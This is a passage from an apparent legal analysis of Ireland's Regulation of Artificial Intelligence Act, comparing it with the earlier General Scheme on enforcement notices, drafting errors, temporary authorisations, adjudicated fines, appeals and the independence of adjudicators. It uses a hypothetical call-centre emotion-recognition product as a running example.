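| 7 | The time limit for an appeal ends. |
| 8 | The judge refuses to suspend the notice. |
| 10 | The recall deadline passes with the software still in use. Without a reasonable excuse, the company has committed an offence. |
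| 12 | The Workplace Relations Commission applies to the High Court for an order against further sales. It also notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have 30 days to object. |
| 30 | The District Court hears the appeal and confirms the notice. |

The officer could also serve a notice on the call centre, because Article 5 bans using such software as well as selling it. The orders listed in section 72 are mostly about supply, and none simply requires someone to stop using a system, so the officer would probably rely on the power to add directions for remedying a breach.

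Even if the company complied with the notice, it could still be fined under a separate procedure, which starts with a notice of suspected non-compliance.

### High Court orders and drafting faults

Under Head 57, an authority could ask the High Court to order immediate compliance with either notice. Subhead (1) provided for an application made without notifying the firm, but subhead (5) required the firm to be notified except in urgent cases. Subhead (2) referred to a "declaration" that subhead (1) did not provide for. The court could refuse the declaration if, among other things, the firm had acted "honestly and responsibly". The declaration probably came from section 819 of the Companies Act 2014, on restricting directors of insolvent companies, which has closely similar wording. Head 57 also did not cover directions to recall a product, so the court could have stopped new sales of the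 call-centre software but could not have enforced its recall from existing customers.

The Act has no equivalent of Head 57. Section 72(10) keeps the separate High Court procedure in Head 56, which requires notice to the firm but allows interim orders. This procedure applies only to prohibition notices. If a firm ignores a contravention notice, the authority would usually have to prosecute or seek a fine.

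Head 56 had two faults. Its offence was failing to comply with "a contravention notice", so on its wording nobody could have been convicted under it for ignoring a prohibition notice. It also required anyone appealing to the District Court to notify "the Commission", which Head 3 defined as the European Commission. The European Commission could then have appeared at the hearing. The drafters probably copied this from the product safety regulations and meant the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission. Section 72 corrects both faults by referring to the prohibition notice and the relevant market surveillance authority.

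Other mistakes were minor. Head 55 cited the wrong paragraph for appeals, and section 71 corrects this. The department's notes cite Article 52 of the AI Act for chatbots and Article 65 for corrective action. Those are the numbers in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which became Articles 50 and 79 in the adopted text.

Section 71 of the Act also has a small fault. It requires an officer to "reasonably suspect" a breach, but the notice must state that the officer holds "the opinion referred to in subsection (1)", and subsection (1) mentions no opinion. A court is unlikely to cancel a notice over this.

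### Temporary authorisation of unassessed systems

A high-risk system normally has to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the AI Act's requirements, before anyone can sell or use it. Head 43 would have let an authority temporarily authorise a system without this assessment. The department gave the example of an emergency response system needed during a natural disaster. Prohibited systems, such as the call-centre software, do not qualify.

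Article 46 of the AI Act allows this only for exceptional reasons of public security or to protect life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. Head 43 required an "urgent public need" and gave health, safety and national security only as examples. This test was too broad, because an Irish statute cannot add exceptions to an EU regulation. Head 43 also did not mention the environment or industrial assets, although "urgent public need" might have covered them.

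Section 55 of the Act refers to Article 46 instead of listing its own grounds, which avoids the problem. An applicant facing refusal has 14 working days to make its case. The Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) gives the period as 14 days, but the Act prevails.

The public may learn less about these authorisations than under the General Scheme. Head 43 required the authority to publish a summary of each decision and its reasons unless this would endanger public safety or national security. Under section 55, the authority only has to inform the AI Office, the European Commission and the other member states.

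## How administrative fines are decided, confirmed and appealed

An officer of the Workplace Relations Commission makes the accusation against the call-centre company, but an independent adjudicator decides whether the company broke the AI Act and how much it should pay. The fine takes effect only when the High Court confirms it. The Department of Enterprise modelled nearly all of this process on a 2023 statute on communications regulation, which it cites in its notes on the individual heads.

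Matheson's *Irish Government Publishes Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) found that the Bill "largely reflects the approach" of the General Scheme. That is true of the order of the steps, but several of the steps changed:

| Step | General Scheme | Irish Act |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's reply to the notice of suspected non-compliance | Period set in the notice | The same |
| Commitments and settlements | Heads 64 and 65 | None |
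| Firm's submissions to the adjudicator | 30 days, plus up to 15 more | 30 working days, or longer if the adjudicator allows |
| Oral hearing on a dispute of fact that nothing else can resolve | Required if the firm asks | At the adjudicator's discretion |
| Submissions on the sanction | 15 working days for the authority, then 15 for the firm | Period set by the adjudicator |
| Sanctions | A fine, an order to stop or remedy the breach, or both | A fine |
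| Authority's role after the finding | Sends it to the firm within 7 days | Adopts or declines it within 14 working days |
| Appeal to the High Court | 28 days | 28 working days |
| Publication of a confirmed decision | Required, with exceptions | Optional |

### The notice and the referral

The notice of suspected non-compliance must set out the officer's grounds and give the firm a period to reply, but neither the General Scheme nor the Irish Act sets a minimum period. Under the General Scheme, the notice could concern any breach of the EU AI Act. Section 79 of the Irish Act covers only breaches for which Article 99 of the AI Act sets a maximum fine. These do not include breaches of the AI literacy duty, so failing to meet that duty cannot by itself lead to a fine.

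The authority may publish the notice on its website before anyone has decided whether the accusation is true. Under Section 81, it must not publish personal data, but it may decide what else to redact. The company could lose customers over a suspicion that an adjudicator later rejects, and the authority may, but need not, publish the finding that clears the company.

After considering the reply, the officer may refer the case for adjudication if the authority consents. The authority then sends the adjudicator the evidence, any earlier prohibition notice, and the officer's view of how far the company cooperated. Under Head 68, the adjudicator would also have received the company's full replies. Section 84 requires only a summary, but section 99 requires the adjudicator to consider the replies themselves, so the company would be wise to send them again.

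### Commitments and settlements

Heads 64 and 65 offered a firm two ways to end a case early. One was a commitment, in which the firm proposed measures to deal with the breach. The authority could consult the public and ask for changes, and could accept the proposal if it dealt with the breach and was clear enough to comply with. After accepting, the authority had to publish the commitment, with limited exceptions, and take no further steps as long as the firm complied. The call-centre company might have promised to remove emotion scoring from every customer's software within a month. If it had broken that promise, the case would have resumed.

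A settlement could include a fine. The officer and the firm agreed on the sanction, and the authority approved it. The firm had 15 days to confirm the terms to an adjudicator, who could then impose the sanction. The High Court still had to confirm it.

The Act that the Oireachtas passed has no section on either. An authority can still reach much the same result informally by declining to refer a case, or by withdrawing it at any time before the adjudicator's finding. But the company could not hold the authority to an informal agreement, and the public might never learn of it. Leaving commitments out is arguably reasonable where the practice is prohibited, because a company that promises to stop is only promising to obey the law. That argument is weaker for a chatbot with a badly worded disclosure, where a quick correction may matter more than a fine.

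### The hearing and the finding

The adjudicator can order either side to answer questions or produce records, including code, and can ask outsiders, such as the company's customers, for information. The adjudicator may also refer a question of law to the High Court. If the company argued that a "stress score" is not an inference of emotion, the adjudicator could ask the court what Article 5 means and would have to follow the answer.

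Suppose the company also claims that its software measures only the speed and volume of speech, while an expert for the Workplace Relations Commission says it predicts anger. If the adjudicator cannot settle this from documents and written answers, they may hold an oral hearing. According to Lynch and Davis, the hearing can be remote, witnesses can give evidence on oath, and the adjudicator can exclude the public only in special circumstances.

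The adjudicator decides whether a breach is more likely than not (the balance of probabilities), a lower standard than in a criminal trial. If there was a breach, the adjudicator "shall" make a finding on the amount of the fine under section 100. Section 101 refers to the fine "if any", so the adjudicator may be able to set none. Only officers, through notices, and the courts can now order sales to stop.

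The authority then has 14 working days to adopt the finding. It may decline if it is not satisfied that a breach took place, but it cannot change the fine or reject a finding in the firm's favour. Section 102(2), which sets this last rule, mistakenly refers to a finding of no infringement "under section 100", which deals only with fines. It should refer to section 99.

Section 104 bars the company from disclosing the finding before publication without the authority's permission. It makes no exception for lawyers, even though the time limit for an appeal is already running. A court would probably be reluctant to convict a company for consulting its solicitor, but asking for permission first would be safer.

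### How large a fine can be

Section 105 of the Irish Act applies the maximum fines in Article 99:

| Breach | Most firms: whichever is higher | Small and medium-sized firms: whichever is lower |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Listed duties, including those of providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and transparency | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
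| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given to an authority or assessment body | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |

Turnover means the firm's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. If the call-centre company had a turnover of €2 billion, its maximum fine would be 7% of that, or €140 million, because this is more than €35 million. For a small firm, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a small firm with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €1.4 million.

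The rule makes the maximum fine jump sharply once a firm is too big to count as medium-sized. A firm just over that limit with a turnover of €60 million could be fined up to €35 million, more than half its annual turnover. McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus extends "certain exemptions" to such firms, which appears to reduce this problem for some fines. Section 105 refers to the firms covered by Article 99(6) without defining them, so a change to that article may apply in Ireland even before the Oireachtas amends the Act.

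These figures are ceilings. For the actual fine, Head 91 listed the factors from Article 99(7) that an adjudicator has to weigh:

- the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected and the damage they suffered
- fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same breach, or under other laws for the same conduct
- the firm's size, turnover and market share
- whether the firm acted intentionally or negligently, and what technical and organisational precautions it had taken
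- whether it reported the breach itself, cooperated with the authorities and reduced the harm
- anything else that makes the breach better or worse, such as the profit from it.

The company in the call-centre case missed its recall deadline, which would count against it. If the Data Protection Commission had already fined it under the GDPR for processing the same recordings, the adjudicator would have to take that fine into account.

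Head 91 added factors such as the firm's excuses and whether it continued the breach after the notice. Section 105 leaves these out and refers to Article 99(7), which is broad enough to include most of them. Section 105 also omits Head 91's power to impose the fine on a parent company or subsidiary as well. This omission is more important, because without that power an authority may find it harder to collect from a subsidiary with few assets.

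Public bodies can also be fined, up to €1 million. Article 99(8) leaves this choice to each member state, and the Department of Enterprise found no clear trend among them. The Department linked its policy to building public trust in AI and encouraging its adoption. If a public hospital used the call-centre software on its switchboard staff, its maximum fine would be €1 million, while a large private hospital could face €35 million or more. Publicity may deter public bodies more than fines do, because fining a state-funded body mostly moves public money around.

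### Appeal, confirmation and publication

The company has 28 working days to appeal to the High Court after the authority notifies it of the adopted finding. It must state all its grounds and provide its evidence at the start, and can add more only with the court's permission. The court can annul the decision for a serious and significant error of law or fact, for several minor errors that together amount to a serious and significant error, or for unfair procedures. It can then send the case back to an adjudicator or substitute its own decision.

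If the company does not appeal, the authority must ask the High Court to confirm the decision. This review is much narrower than an appeal, because the court must accept the adjudicator's findings of fact and confirm the decision unless it contains an obvious and fundamental error of law or the fine is manifestly excessive. A company that denies that its software inferred emotions therefore has to appeal. One that objects only to the size of the fine could wait for the confirmation hearing, but would have to show that the fine was manifestly excessive. The court can reduce such a fine itself.

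The authority must also ask the company to consent to confirmation. If the company consents, the court can deal with the application without hearing from it. A confirmed fine can be enforced like any other court judgment for a debt.

The General Scheme and the Act differ on further appeals. Head 105 of the General Scheme allowed a firm that lost its High Court appeal to go to the Court of Appeal, but restricted appeals against confirmation decisions. Under section 109 of the Act, a firm that loses its High Court appeal can go further only if the High Court certifies a point of law of exceptional public importance, but the section does not mention confirmation decisions. A firm that never appealed to the High Court may therefore have a wider right to go to the Court of Appeal than one that did, which was probably not intended.

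Head 104 also let people who were affected by a decision, but were not its subject, apply for judicial review within 14 days of its publication. The Act has no special rule for this, so the ordinary rules on judicial review presumably apply.

An authority may publish a finding under section 103 as soon as the finding is adopted, before any judge has seen it, and may also publish the confirmed decision under section 115. Neither is required, so the public record of fines may depend on what each authority chooses to publish.

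A fine was unlikely to be confirmed in the first few months after 31 July 2026. The periods for submissions to the adjudicator and for an appeal total 58 working days, or nearly twelve weeks, not counting the time needed for the investigation, the decision and the court proceedings. The Minister also had to set the criteria for adjudicators, appoint them and prescribe the terms of their contracts.

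### Whether the adjudicators are independent

The AI Office nominates adjudicators and the Minister for Enterprise appoints them. The authority bringing the case then signs a contract with the adjudicator and pays their fees. Adjudicators who want more work may therefore avoid disappointing the authorities that pay them.

The General Scheme had four main safeguards. Head 74 required adjudicators to withdraw from cases in which they had a conflict of interest. Head 75 generally barred them from acting as investigators and let the Minister prohibit private contact between them and the officers on a case. Head 76 allowed a Chief Adjudicator to assign a case to three or more adjudicators sitting together. Head 77 required regulations on adjudicators' terms of office, which had to be either non-renewable or renewable on independently assessed criteria. The Government could remove an adjudicator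 only after an independent assessment.

These rules did not fully resolve the concern about payment. Under the department's note to Head 72, each authority would "draw down" an adjudicator from a panel, which might have let it choose who judged its case. Head 78 also let the authority assign its own employees to assist the adjudicator, although they would not have taken instructions from the authority in that work.

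The Act deals with payment better. The AI Office assigns the adjudicator without ministerial direction, and every adjudicator receives the same daily amount whatever the result, so an authority cannot pick a favourable adjudicator or reward one.

The Act is weaker on security of office. The Minister decides how long each adjudicator serves, and there is no rule on renewal. The Government can remove an adjudicator for a conflict of interest that it considers significant, without an independent assessment. The Act also does not expressly ban private contact with officers, though the Minister or the AI Office could add a ban through contract terms or procedural rules. The AI Office's double role is another difficulty, because it could help the Workplace Relations Commission find an engineer to examine the software and also assign the adjudicator who weighs the engineer's evidence.

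An authority pays the adjudicator for every working day between the assignment and the finding, including the 30 or so in which the adjudicator may only be waiting for the firm's submissions. Adjudicators therefore earn more when cases are slow. The cost may also discourage smaller authorities from referring cases, since each side bears its own costs and the authority does not keep the fine.

Independence is also a constitutional matter. Article 34 of the Irish Constitution reserves the administration of justice to judges in courts, but Article 37 lets other people exercise limited judicial powers in non-criminal matters. In *Zalewski v Adjudication Officer* (2021), the Supreme Court held that adjudicators at the Workplace Relations Commission were administering justice when they decided employment disputes, and that Article 37 allowed this. But it found the blanket ban on public hearings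 and the lack of any provision for evidence on oath unconstitutional. The AI adjudicators are a separate group, but the Bill's rules on public hearings and oaths meet both objections.

A firm facing a €140 million fine could still argue that the power to impose it is not "limited", or that so large a punishment is criminal in substance. The state's best answer is that no fine is binding until a judge confirms it, and that the firm can challenge the facts on appeal. This answer is fairly strong, though a little weaker because the confirmation hearing is narrow. The adjudicator's discretion to refuse an oral hearing is easier to challenge, at least where the case depends on which witness is telling the truth.

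### Authorities with their own procedures

The Central Bank uses its existing Administrative Sanctions Procedure, rather than adjudicators, for the financial firms it regulates. Heads 39 to 40A proposed this, and section 133 of the Act provides for it. The Bank can impose the fines in Article 99 in addition to its usual sanctions. Section 133 also covers cases under section 33AV of the Central Bank Act 1942, which lets the Bank resolve a suspected breach by agreement. Unlike the call-centre company, a bank accused over its credit-scoring system could therefore settle its case formally.

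Four other regulators had told the department that using their own procedures might be more efficient: the Data Protection Commission, ComReg, Coimisiún na Meán and the Workplace Relations Commission. Section 78 instead places all four under the general procedure, along with seven other authorities. The Data Protection Commission may therefore have to follow two procedures for the same recordings, its own for the GDPR and the adjudicators' for the AI Act.

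The Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, which the department's note did not mention, does get its own procedure. One of its officers writes a draft report, and the firm has at least 28 days to respond. The final report is not allowed to recommend a fine. Three or more of the Commission's members then decide the case, excluding any member who ordered the investigation. The procedure covers breaches of the high-risk and transparency rules but not of Article 5. If a talking toy manipulated children in a way that Article 5 prohibits, the authority responsible for toys could not use this procedure to fine the manufacturer.
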